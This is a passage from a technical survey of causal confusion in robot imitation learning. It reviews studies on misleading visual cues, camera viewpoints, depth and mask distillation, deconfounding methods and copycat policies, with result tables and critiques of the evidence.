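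The researchers measured how well J predicted average success in the changed scenes, using R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, and Spearman's ρ, which compares rank orders. They describe the relationship as strong on both measures. Accuracy on ImageNet and a preference for shape over texture predicted little among the transformers. Success in the original scene was positively related to success in the changed scenes, with notable exceptions such as the smaller MVP.

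The sample is small, because only ten of the 15 encoders are vision transformers. With ten independent encoders, an observed correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.95. These ten are not independent, since several share a training method. Three of them are masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. The comparisons with ImageNet accuracy and shape preference omit all three because no suitable classifiers were available for them. The Jaccard index was therefore tested on a different set of encoders, which may partly explain its apparent advantage.

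Still, the link has a plausible explanation, since a new tablecloth should affect the representation less if attention stays on the mug. In one example, MVP's attention moved to a sugar box added to the scene. Encoders with a higher Jaccard index also kept the highest success rates as the number of extra objects grew.

But the index measures whether attention falls on labelled objects, including ones that don't matter to the expert. An encoder could outline the lamp on the edge of the mug shelf perfectly, and a policy trained on that encoder could still base its actions on the lamp instead of the shelf.

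Burns and colleagues also ran a small physical test. They trained a two-armed robot on 50 demonstrations that began with picking up a screwdriver, then tested it after moving the screwdriver and changing the direction of the light. The robot succeeded in four of ten attempts when training started from MoCo's weights, and in none of ten when it started from MVP's. If the two sets of weights were equally good, all four successes would fall to MoCo by chance about 4% of the time.

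The researchers chose these two encoders to illustrate their hypothesis, and the encoders also differ in objective, data and augmentation. They give no success rates for the original arrangement, so MVP's policy may have been bad at the task before anything changed. Its failure does fit the hypothesis. It could not locate the screwdriver, whereas MoCo's policy located it reliably and more often failed to find the right place to grip.

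### Moving the camera

Moving the camera changes the image but not the task. An encoder still can't ignore the change completely, because the policy needs to know where objects are relative to the gripper. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a policy help it work from new viewpoints. They kept the training data and the basic action head fixed and changed one design choice at a time, which avoids much of the confounding in comparisons of published encoders.

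The policy keeps a separate vector for each image patch (dense visual tokens) instead of compressing the whole image into one vector. It labels each patch with its three-dimensional position relative to the robot's base, calculated from a depth measurement and the camera's known position. It also gives the gripper and each planned movement positions in the same coordinates, so the action head can directly relate the handle's position to the gripper's.

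The labels enter the attention calculation through rotary encoding. For one coordinate, the score between a query vector q at position p and a key vector k at position p′ is

score = q · R(p′ − p)k

where R is a rotation whose angle depends on the distance between the two positions. If the gripper is at 0.5 m and the handle at 0.7 m, the difference is 0.2 m wherever the camera stands. With ordinary labels, which give a patch's row and column in the image, the relation between gripper and handle changes whenever the camera moves.

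The main experiment used three simulated tasks with cameras placed at random in both training and testing. The score for the cabinet task is how far the policy opened the door, as a percentage of the expert's result, and the score for the other two is the success rate. Scores are averages over three seeds, and the cabinet test had 100 cases.

| Design | Cabinet | Placing a can | Assembly | Average |
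|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 | 63.5 |
| Patches compressed by max pooling | 35.1 | 61.3 | 22.7 | 39.7 |
| Row-and-column positions | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 | 44.1 |
| Frozen DINOv2 encoder | 59.8 | 88.0 | 29.0 | 58.9 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder | 59.3 | 93.3 | 32.0 | 61.5 |
| Small convolutional encoder | 60.9 | 84.7 | 26.0 | 57.2 |

The full design uses a DINOv2 encoder with extra connections between camera views. Replacing it with any of the other encoders lowered performance by 2 to 6 points on average. Compressing the patches lowered it by about 24 points, and using row-and-column positions lowered it by about 19. A frozen encoder with three-dimensional positions did better than the full encoder without them. When the camera moved, how the policy used the visual features affected performance more than the choice of encoder did.

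Compression reduced performance much less when the camera was fixed, so a test with a fixed camera would have hidden most of the problem. When separate policies were trained and tested from fixed camera positions, those using max pooling opened the cabinet to 60.0% of the expert's result, compared with 69.1% for those using the full design.

These scores show that a policy can learn to handle many camera positions, but the test positions came from the same range as the training positions. Nakura and colleagues also tested the cabinet task from higher and more oblique positions outside that range. The full design lost the most points, falling from 64.4 to 51.4, but still scored highest. A policy that redrew the scene from standard viewpoints fell from 52.8 to 45.6, and one that received the camera's position as an extra input fell from 39.5 to 29.8.

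They then trained policies on 2,358 simulated demonstrations with five microwaves and tested them on a physical robot. Each policy had 30 trials, ten with each of three camera pairs. The full design did better than both alternatives at grasping the handle and opening the door. Its training included random colours, textures, lighting and backgrounds, and the physical cameras stood within the range of positions used in simulation.

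The method needs calibrated depth cameras in both training and use. It tolerated the calibration errors that the researchers expected in practice, but its performance fell as they added noise to the depth measurements. Someone who knocks a camera on a robot arm would have to recalibrate it, because otherwise the method would label every patch with a precise but wrong location.

### Learning from depth maps and object masks

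Depth and object outlines can also help if the policy has them only in training. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *All-For-One*, trained a teacher policy on camera images together with estimated depth maps and masks of the relevant objects. Large pretrained vision models produced the maps and masks. A second policy, the student, received only the camera images and the robot's joint readings. It learned to copy the expert's actions while keeping its representation z close to the teacher's three representations:

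loss = BC loss + λ Σ_m (1 − cos(z, z_m))

Here m stands for the image, the depth map or the mask, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The weight λ falls from 1 to 0 as the student's success approaches the teacher's, so training ends as ordinary BC.

On seven simulated tasks, with 25 runs for each of five seeds, the student succeeded 92.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the same small network trained without a teacher. Most of the gain came from the task of moving an object with a simulated hand, where success rose from 48.8% to 84.0%. For each training run, Lee and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the highest success, which can raise scores for every method.

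The student also outperformed its teacher, which scored 87.1%. The teacher scored 94.4% when the simulator supplied exact depth and masks, so errors in the estimated depth and masks probably explain much of the gap. The researchers inspected 150 of the teacher's runs on the object-moving task. The teacher succeeded in 88 of 101 runs without a visible error in the depth map or mask, but in only 22 of 49 runs with one. The student doesn't depend on those estimates after training.

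The physical tests used a robot arm and 35 demonstrations per task. Each method had 30 runs per task in familiar scenes and 30 in changed ones, divided among three training seeds. The baseline was the same network as the student, trained without a teacher. Theia is an encoder that others trained to reproduce the features of several large vision models. Scores are the average percentage of each task completed, so a run that put one of three objects in the bin could earn partial credit.

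| Task | Baseline, familiar / changed | Theia, familiar / changed | All-For-One, familiar / changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweeping strawberries | 68.9 / 48.9 | 66.7 / 44.4 | 74.4 / 60.0 |
| Packing a toolbox | 47.5 / 43.3 | 50.0 / 41.7 | 49.2 / 46.7 |
| Putting objects in a bin | 60.0 / 37.8 | 58.9 / 43.3 | 70.0 / 51.1 |
| Average | 58.8 / 43.3 | 58.5 / 43.1 | 64.5 / 52.6 |

All-For-One beat the baseline by an average of 9.3 points in changed scenes, but it was already 5.7 points ahead in familiar scenes. Only about 3.5 points of its lead therefore come from losing less performance when the scene changed. That difference is uncertain, because the reported spread around each average in changed scenes is between 3 and 5 points. Lee and colleagues give significance tests only for the simulated tasks.

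The changed-scene average combines five conditions, each used in two of the ten runs per seed: a new desk mat, new lighting, extra clutter, more varied object positions, and all of these changes together. Across seeds, each method had only six runs per task with new lighting alone, too few to show whether depth and masks made it less sensitive to light. The four runs per seed with more varied object positions also required different actions from the policy.

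The simulated results don't show whether depth or masks mattered more. Students scored 89.3% when their teachers had only depth, 91.5% when they had only masks, and 92.6% when they had both, but these differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The study also leaves open whether the method would help larger policies such as vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn images and instructions into actions.

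For safety, the type of failure matters as well as the score. In the sweeping task, the researchers ended a run if the robot pushed the wrong object across the line, ran out of time, or swept empty space more than five times. The first error could do damage in a kitchen, while the other two mostly waste time. An average completion score does not show how often each failure happened, so a policy could score higher in changed scenes and still push the wrong object more often.

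## Experiments that add a misleading cue to the observation

When a policy fails in a changed scene, it is often unclear whether it relied on a misleading cue. Researchers can test this directly by adding a cue themselves. They train two policies on the same demonstrations, one with the cue in its observations and one without, and compare how the two perform when they act.

### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues use an imagined car that learns from recordings of a human driver to explain the problem. Model A receives an image of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard covered. Both models predict the driver's recorded actions well. B also drives well on the road. A has more information but drives worse, because it brakes only when the light is on.

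Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps, and the driver brakes ten times for 20 steps each. The light in each image is on if the driver braked on the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only on the first step of each braking period and the first step after it, so it makes 20 errors and is 98% accurate. Ten of those errors fall on the steps that matter most, when the driver has just noticed a pedestrian, but these steps make up only 1% of the recording. The rule would score about the same on recordings held back from training, because the driver's own braking controls the light there too. On the road, the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on, so a car following the rule never brakes.

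De Haan and colleagues describe the situation with a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The previous observation and action have arrows to every part of the current observation. Some parts of the current observation, such as the pedestrian, have arrows to the driver's current action, but the light has none. The light still correlates with the action because the previous moment influences both. Braking for the pedestrian a moment ago turned on the light, and the driver is still braking because the pedestrian is still there.

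Once the policy drives, its own actions control the light, so the light no longer indicates what the driver would do. The link between the pedestrian and the driver's action stays the same. A policy that responds only to the true causes is therefore the most robust to this distribution shift.

### Why recordings cannot settle the question

An experiment could show which parts of the observation cause the expert's action. The experimenter would switch the light on and off while keeping the road the same, and watch whether the driver's braking changed. Statisticians write the probability of an action A in such an experiment as p(A | do(X)), where do(X) means that the experimenter sets the observation X instead of waiting for it to occur. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a model that predicts the expert's action correctly for every such setting must have the right set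 of causes.

One could also try to find the causes statistically, without an experiment. In this causal graph, a true cause should still give information about the expert's action once the previous observation and action are known, while a misleading cue should not. De Haan and colleagues applied this test to MountainCar, a simulated task where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, with the previous action added to the observation as a misleading cue.

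| Part of the observation | Information about the expert's action (bits) | Information left after accounting for the previous step (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (misleading cue) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Almost no information remained in any row, so none of the three would count as a cause under this test. Slightly more remained for the misleading cue than for the true causes. The test fails because the previous state and action fully determine the car's current position, which therefore adds no information. Many tasks have such predictable parts. De Haan and colleagues mention the frame of the car around the windscreen, which never changes, and any goal that stays fixed throughout a task.

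### Adding the previous action to five tasks

De Haan and colleagues tested whether such a cue harms real policies in MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning. In the confounded version of each task, the observation included the expert's previous action, as an extra entry in the state readings for MountainCar and Hopper and as a small symbol on the screen for the Atari games. In the original version, random noise filled the extra entry, and the game screens were unchanged.

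The policies for both versions used the same network design and demonstrations, and all reached near-zero error on held-out expert data, but their rewards were very different. With more demonstrations, the policies trained on original observations approached the expert's reward. Those trained on confounded observations either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had a lower validation loss than the original one but also a lower reward, so choosing between them by prediction error would have selected the worse policy.

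This is strong evidence that the cue caused the failure, since it was the only difference between the two versions. It doesn't show how often such cues occur naturally, because the researchers added this one themselves and made it as informative as possible. They give driving policies that receive past observations, covered in the next section, as a more natural case.

Adding the cue did not significantly change GAIL's training curves, probably because GAIL trains on the policy's own runs, where a policy that relies on its previous action soon stops resembling the expert. But GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, and it never did better than chance on the Atari games.

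### Searching for the expert's causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train policies that use different parts of the observation and then find out which policy works. It has three steps.

1. **Separate the image into factors.** A β-VAE is a reconstruction encoder with an extra penalty, weighted by β, that encourages each number in the representation to describe a different aspect of the scene. Ideally, one number gives the height of the ball and another gives the printed symbol. The researchers trained this network on frames from both expert and random play, and used 30 numbers for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. For MountainCar and Hopper the state readings already served as factors.
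2. **Train one policy for every subset of factors.** A mask G has a 1 for each factor the policy may use and a 0 for each factor it may not. The policy is π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies each factor by its entry in the mask. Training draws masks at random, so one network learns to act with any subset.
3. **Choose the subset.** With 30 factors there are about a billion subsets, too many to try. The algorithm instead estimates a weight for each factor by linear regression, which assumes that the factors' contributions add up. It favours factors with higher weights in later rounds and finally keeps those whose weights are positive.

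The data for the regression can come from trial runs or from the expert. In a trial run, the policy plays an episode using one subset, and the algorithm records the total reward. With expert queries, the algorithm collects states by running a mixture of the policies. It then queries the expert on the states where the policies' actions differ most, and scores each subset by how well its policy matches the expert's answers. In the brake-light example, the useful query is a state with a pedestrian ahead and the light off, because a policy that uses the light and one that ignores it would act differently.

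On MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs led to the correct subset and recovered most of the lost reward within tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, they raised the confounded policy to the level of a policy trained on original images through the same kind of encoder. The encoder itself lowered performance somewhat, because BC could not adjust it. Trial runs also improved performance substantially on Enduro.

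For Pong, the researchers also checked which factors the search had rejected by replacing them with random values and redrawing the screen. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the printed digit changed or became unreadable, as expected if the search had found the true causes of the expert's actions.

Expert queries worked on MountainCar and Hopper and needed far fewer answers than DAgger, which took hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. But expert queries were ineffective on the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

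### When the factors are mixed

If one number in the representation combines the pedestrian with the brake light, no subset of the numbers can include the pedestrian without the brake light. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar by applying a fixed random rotation to the three state readings. Each resulting number mixed all three readings, though together they held the same information. The table gives the reward after the search; values closer to zero are better.

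| How the algorithm chose the subset | Separated factors | Mixed factors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trial runs | −137 | −145 |
| 20 expert queries | −140 | −165 |

Mixing the factors lowered the reward by 8 points with trial runs and by 25 with expert queries. De Haan and colleagues call the difference significant but report no measure of spread with these averages. A rotation of three numbers is also a milder case than an encoder for camera images, where each of hundreds of numbers may respond to many objects.

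They acknowledge that they tested the remedy only in fairly simple, artificial settings and leave realistic ones to future work. The trial runs raise two further difficulties. Each run needs a score, which ordinary imitation learning does not require, and the runs let flawed policies act. In a self-driving car, some of those policies would ignore pedestrians, so the search would have to take place in a simulator.

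Choosing factors by reward also favours faithfulness in return over faithfulness in features. In the example of the delivery robot in the hallway, the expert used the colour of a lamp to choose between two equally good routes. Ignoring the colour would not lower the reward in trial runs, so the search might discard it even though it was a true cause of the expert's actions. This conflict did not arise in the five tasks, because the factors that caused the expert's actions were also the ones needed to play well.

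### Varying the starting state

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to choose the factors without using a reward or asking the expert further questions. The method needs control over how each demonstration starts. When a recording starts, the expert has not acted yet, so a cue that normally shows the previous action cannot reflect anything the expert did. If the researchers also set the starting state at random, no hidden common cause can link that state to the cue.

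The method begins with a β-VAE trained on random behaviour. The expert then demonstrates the task from many random starting states. For each factor, the algorithm looks for a state variable that passes two tests:

- its starting value is statistically related to the factor in the first image;
- its starting value is also statistically related to at least one expert action within the next H steps.

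If no state variable passes both tests, the algorithm masks the factor. Suppose a cart has to balance a pole. The pole's starting angle affects how the pole looks and how the expert pushes the cart, so the algorithm keeps the factor for the angle. The colour of a square in the corner, which normally shows the previous push, is unrelated to any starting value, so the algorithm masks its factor. The decoder then redraws every image with the masked factor set to zero, and BC trains on the redrawn images.

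The algorithm tests for a relation with Hoeffding's D, a statistic between −0.5 and 1 that is positive when two quantities depend on each other in any way. Each recording supplies one pair of values. A β-VAE never separates factors perfectly, so the algorithm ignores values of D below a small threshold.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, as the number of recordings grows without limit, the algorithm almost surely never masks a factor that influences the expert. The theorem assumes that:

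- the causal relations stay the same over time;
- the expert responds only to information that comes from the underlying state;
- the expert responds to a factor within H steps if at all;
- every starting state has some chance of occurring;
- the probabilities involved vary smoothly, and every causal link leaves a statistical trace in the data from ordinary starts.

The guarantee protects true causes from removal, but it does not ensure that the algorithm will find every misleading cue. Two further results show that, with unlimited data and random starts, the algorithm masks every misleading factor that it would have masked with ordinary starts. It also masks factors that were linked to the starting state only through a hidden common cause.

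Pfrommer and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with 64-by-64-pixel images, a cart with a pole and a two-jointed arm called Reacher. The cue on Reacher was a red dot whose position showed the two previous motor commands. In both tasks, the masked policy did much better than ordinary BC. On the cart task, it did nearly as well as a policy for which the researchers had covered the cue by hand with a white square. On Reacher, it did worse than the hand-covered version, and they attribute the gap to imperfect separation of the factors.

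Random starts may be harder to arrange outside a simulator. The algorithm needs the numerical starting state as well as the image, so someone has to measure that state. The theorem also requires that every starting state be possible, which for a car would include starting with a pedestrian a metre from the bumper. Pfrommer and colleagues say the most significant limitation beyond their stated assumptions is that the cues must be visible and cleanly separable.

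### Asking the demonstrator what matters

The demonstrator often knows which objects matter and could say so. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea and supports it with an argument from linear regression.

Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands 20 cm to the right of a bowl. Let c be the cup's position and b the bowl's position, both in centimetres from the left edge of the table. Any rule of the form

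target = w · c + (1 − w) · (b + 20)

sends the gripper to the right place in every demonstration, whatever the value of w. With w at 1 the robot uses only the cup, and with w at 0 it uses only the bowl. If someone then moves the bowl 10 cm and leaves the cup where it was, the gripper misses by 5 cm with w at 0.5 and by 10 cm with w at 0.

The demonstrated actions are U = ZW*, where each row of Z holds the inputs at one moment and W* holds the correct weights. When some inputs are exact linear functions of others, there are non-zero matrices V with ZV = 0. The weights W* + V then fit the demonstrations as well as W* does, and adding demonstrations with the same relation between inputs does not distinguish them. The two sets of weights give different actions at test time if the inputs no longer have that relation.

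This argument holds only when the relation is exact, but Dai and colleagues apply it to any non-zero correlation. If the bowl strays from its usual place in a few demonstrations, a linear model can in principle learn the right weights given enough demonstrations. Dai and colleagues also claim that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Their own variance formula gives a total squared error proportional to the number of features divided by the number of samples, so the data needed for a given error grows only linearly.

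Before a demonstration, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects so the camera can track them. During the demonstration, the teacher names what matters, for example "pick up the cup". A pretrained vision model finds the named and marked objects, and the program blacks out the rest of the image. Training then has two phases.

In the first phase, an encoder and a policy learn from the blacked-out images. Part of the representation must reproduce the marker positions, while the rest can hold whatever else helps predict the actions, such as whether an indicator light is on. In the second phase, a new encoder receives the full images and learns to match the representation that the first encoder produced from the blacked-out ones. The robot uses this second encoder when it acts, so it no longer needs markers or spoken hints.

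In the second phase, the new encoder could infer the cup's position from the bowl and still match its targets perfectly if the bowl always stands beside the cup. Dai and colleagues allow for extra images with other arrangements, which need markers and words but no demonstrated actions. Such images would prevent this if they showed the cup and the bowl apart.

### What the robot tests of CIVIL show

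Dai and colleagues tested CIVIL on a robot arm with four tasks and deliberately put a misleading cue in the demonstrations of each. They used 10 demonstrations for the button task and 20 for each of the others. A yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press, and a bowl always stood in front of the cup it had to pick up. In the cooking task, a tomato can was present whenever the expert stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle whenever the expert scooped meat. In the fourth task, the robot had to pull a bowl that always held a plastic eggplant and stood behind a carrot. In the tests, these pairings no longer held.

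CIVIL succeeded more often than both alternatives on all four tasks. One alternative received the spoken instructions. The other received outlines of the relevant objects and succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because it also used the full image and often lost track of objects near the gripper. Most tests also moved the target to new places, so it is hard to tell how much of CIVIL's gain came from ignoring the cue. The cooking task gives the clearest evidence of this effect because the pan never moved.

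The researchers also ran a study in which ten people each had five minutes to teach the robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. In that time, people gave about nine demonstrations with markers and words, or about eleven without. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests and BC in about 40%. Each figure comes from nine arrangements and three training runs.

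This study included random clutter but no object that correlated with the right action. The robot failed to pick up the cup in 48% of tests with BC and 15% with CIVIL, although the cup always started in the same place. Part of CIVIL's advantage may therefore come from the more precise positions that the markers provide rather than from ignoring misleading objects. Eight of the ten people had worked with robots before.

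Dai and colleagues note that a teacher may forget an essential object or name an irrelevant one. A teacher may also respond to a cue, such as the sound of liquid in a cup, without being aware of it. CIVIL would then learn the task as the teacher describes it, which may differ from how the teacher performs it.

### Cues that do not depend on the learner's actions

In the experiments by de Haan and colleagues and by Pfrommer and colleagues, the cues all showed a previous action. A cue can also follow directly from the state the expert responds to, like the lamp that lights up when the upper mug shelf is full.

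As long as the lamp works, trial runs that use the lamp earn the same reward as those that use the shelf. Random starting states do not distinguish the two either, because the contents of the shelf affect both the lamp and the expert's choice. The lamp therefore passes both of Pfrommer and colleagues' tests.

Parekh, Culbertson and Losey (2026), in *TransMASK*, try to find the relevant factors from the demonstrations alone. They train a mask together with the policy, using only the imitation loss. The method relies on irrelevant factors varying while the expert's action stays the same. A table that changes colour between demonstrations provides this variation, but a lamp that always matches the shelf does not, so Dai and colleagues' regression argument applies in full to the lamp. TransMASK also assumes separated factors, though Parekh and colleagues suggest that outlines from a pretrained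 vision model can provide them. The abstract reports a gain of at least 30% over other methods in changed scenes, but the introduction reports about 9%, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The last column of this table follows from how each method works. None of the studies tested the lamp.

| Remedy | Extra information needed | Effect on the shelf lamp |
|---|---|---|
| De Haan and colleagues, trial runs | A score for every run | May keep it unless it fails during a run |
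| De Haan and colleagues, expert queries | Expert answers in new states | May keep it unless it fails in one of those states |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | Control and measurement of starting states | Keeps it |
| Dai and colleagues | Markers and words for the relevant objects | Hides it in the first phase, but the second encoder may use it |
| Parekh and colleagues | None beyond separated factors | No evidence against it |

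To remove the lamp reliably, someone has to break its link with the shelf, for example by unscrewing the bulb during some demonstrations.

All these remedies also assume that the learner can see the true causes. Pfrommer and colleagues mention a human driver who hears a horn that the camera cannot record. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard in the brake-light example as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light. If the hazard is outside the image, covering the light removes a bad cue but leaves the policy nothing better to use. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes de Haan and colleagues' remedy and related ones as heuristic or environment-specific.

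### Tests with robot images

Two recent studies use image features closer to those in current robots, and both use ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers), a policy that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained ACT on a simulated two-armed robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other. Six other cubes lay on the table during training. When the researchers removed them, ACT's performance dropped sharply, even though the table was less cluttered.

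Their version, Causal-ACT, applies de Haan and colleagues' search over subsets to the features of a standard image network, without a β-VAE. Once the cubes were gone, it did much better than ordinary ACT and about as well as training with varied scenes. The paper also argues that separated factors are unnecessary, because its theorem shows that the rule linking the expert's causes to the action can be learned even if parts of the observation influence one another. The theorem doesn't help in the rotated MountainCar task, where every number contains some of the misleading cue, so no subset can exclude it.

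In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested different remedies in simulation and on a physical robot arm. ACT learned from 100 demonstrations per task to put an object in a container, which stayed in one place in the first task and moved in the second. No other objects were in view, so colour alone was enough to find the object. When the researchers added lookalike objects and containers, ACT's success rate fell from 98.5% to 39.5% on the first task and from 99.7% to 14.0% on the second.

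They measured each stage of the second task separately. With three other objects of the same colour in view, the robot picked up the right object only 39.2% of the time. When it did, it lifted the object in 93.8% of cases and then placed it correctly in 95.5%. Two containers of the same shape hardly affected picking but reduced correct placement to 33.9%. The policy could still carry out the movements but often chose the wrong target, so in a kitchen it might pour from the wrong bottle.

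One remedy was to paste lookalikes into the training images. A fuller version, ACT-Modified, also trained the network's attention to focus on the relevant object and gave the policy a small picture of its target. The table shows success when lookalike objects and containers were present.

| Policy | Simulation, fixed container | Simulation, moving container | Robot arm, fixed container | Robot arm, moving container |
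|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ACT | 39.5% | 14.0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pasted lookalikes only | 100.0% | 64.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ACT-Modified | 94.5% | 88.5% | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Without lookalikes, standard ACT and ACT-Modified did about equally well on the robot arm, so the gain did not come from handling objects better in general. The picture of the target gives ACT-Modified information that the other policies lack. Pasting in lookalikes needs no such picture at test time, but the engineer has to know what kind of distraction to expect.

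Chavan and colleagues also compared the networks' internal representations with and without lookalikes. During placement, the representation changed least in the policy trained only with pasted lookalikes. After picking up and lifting the object, that policy placed it correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 100% for ACT-Modified, whose representation changed more but separated left and right container positions more clearly. An encoder can therefore be little affected by distractions and still lose information that the policy needs. The comparison covers three policies and shows only a correlation.

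In a more conclusive, direct test, the researchers gave ACT-Modified a picture of the wrong cup. It chose that cup in 35% to 91% of cases, up from at most 1%. The picture therefore controls the choice of target, and an error in it would send even a well-trained arm to the wrong object.

A policy can also come to depend on a hint. Chavan and colleagues trained a VLA to sort medical instruments, with a visual highlight on the right destination. When the destination depended on the instrument's condition, the VLA chose correctly in ten of ten trials with the highlight and five of ten without it, although the condition was visible in the images in both cases.

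## Experiments with past observations and past actions

De Haan and colleagues created their misleading cue by adding the expert's previous action to the observation. A policy with memory can get the same cue from unmodified observations, because two successive camera images often show what the expert has just done.

Engineers often give a policy its last few observations as well as the current one, because the extra observations contain useful information. Two images from a car's camera, taken a tenth of a second apart, show how fast the car in front is moving, which a single image can't. A longer history can also reveal intent, such as whether a robot arm above a table is about to pick up a mug or has just put one down. This creates a difficulty, because experts usually keep doing what they were doing a moment ago, so the previous action predicts the next one very well.

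### A car that never starts

Suppose a recording of a car trip stores ten images a second. The car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and then drives for 70, so the recording has 300 steps of braking followed by 700 of accelerating. One policy compares the last two images to see whether the car was moving, and repeats whatever the driver was doing. It is wrong once in 1,000 steps, when the light turns green. A second policy looks at the traffic light, which covers only a few pixels, and misreads it 1% of the time, so it makes about ten mistakes.

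As with the brake light, both BC and a test on held-out recordings would favour the policy that copies. On the road, however, that policy starts from rest, receives two identical images and brakes, so the next two images are identical too and the car never moves. The second policy drives, with an occasional jerk.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, use a similar example and call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's successive actions are strongly correlated and the history makes the previous action easy to recover. A high frame rate lowers the error rate of copying the previous action. With one image a second, copying would still be wrong once, but in only 100 steps, so its error rate would be no better than that of the policy that watches the light.

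### Better predictions, worse driving

Wang and colleagues compared driving policies with and without history in the video game GTA V, and de Haan and colleagues reprint their results. Both policies had the same architecture and received an overhead image, but only one also received the car's past positions. Perplexity measures prediction error on held-out recordings, so lower is better.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
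|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but covered only 54% of the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

The size of the harm is uncertain because the ± figures are large relative to the differences, and the table does not define them. If they are standard deviations across runs, it would take about 16 runs of each policy for the difference in collisions to reach twice its standard error, and about six for the difference in interventions. If they are standard errors, both differences are smaller than one standard error. Distance has no ± figure. All three driving measures differ in the same direction, but they probably come from the same drives, so they are not independent evidence.

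The safest conclusion is that better prediction did not lead to better driving in this test. The table doesn't report how often the policy repeated its own actions, so it can't show that copying was the cause.

### Measuring how much a policy copies

Wen and colleagues looked directly for copying in six simulated bodies: an ant, a half-cheetah, a one-legged hopper, a humanoid, a reaching arm and a two-legged walker. They removed velocities from the observations, leaving only joint positions, so a single observation could not show how the body was moving. Their standard BC policy received two successive observations.

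They then trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six tasks, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The clone's prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's on Hopper and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the less of the expert's reward it tended to earn. Some half-cheetahs never started to move, and a walker fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent.

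Policies with two observations still scored higher than policies with one on five of the six tasks, so copying can limit the benefit of past observations without eliminating it.

### Hiding the previous action

Wen and colleagues try to remove the cue from the state representation. The encoder maps the two observations to a representation e. Alongside the encoder and action head, they train an adversary, a network that predicts the previous action from e, and they train the encoder to make this prediction fail.

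The researchers give the adversary the true next action as well as e. The adversary can then benefit only from information in e that the next action does not already provide, so the encoder is trained to remove only that information. If the adversary received only e, the encoder would be trained to remove everything about the previous action. Because the previous and next actions are usually alike, it would then lose much of what it needs to predict the next one.

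At the traffic light, the adversary is given the information that the driver is about to accelerate. It usually predicts that the driver was already accelerating, which is correct except when the light has just changed. At that moment, its prediction is wrong unless e shows that the car was still braking. Training pushes the encoder to drop this information, which a copycat policy needs.

The full objective, which the encoder and action head minimise while the adversary maximises it, is

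error in predicting a_t + λ · KL − α · error in predicting a_{t−1} from e and a_t

Here a_t is the next action, a_{t−1} is the previous one, and λ and α are weights. The KL term is an information bottleneck. The encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in e, and the action head receives a random draw from that distribution. The penalty grows as the distribution moves away from a standard normal one, so any information the encoder passes on adds to the loss. Training uses only the recordings, with no trial runs or further questions to the expert.

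The table gives the average reward per episode. For the learners, ± is the standard deviation across five training runs.

| Task | BC, one observation | BC, two observations | Wen and colleagues' method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 ± 148 | 1750 ± 146 | 2150 ± 34 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 ± 40 | 293 ± 83 | 1086 ± 262 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 ± 58 | 565 ± 80 | 671 ± 61 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 ± 5 | −64 ± 4 | −54 ± 4 | −10 |
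| Walker2d | 363 ± 86 | 592 ± 124 | 1296 ± 288 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 ± 36 | 820 ± 60 | 1250 ± 42 | 1336 |

The method outperformed BC on all six tasks, but its policy earned only 14% of the expert's reward on Humanoid. With 1,000 expert queries (500,000 on Humanoid), DAgger outperformed the method on every task, though only slightly on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah.

Both the bottleneck and the adversary contributed to the method's performance. On Hopper, the score fell from 1086 to 683 without the bottleneck, to 473 without the adversary, and to 322 when the adversary did not see the next action.

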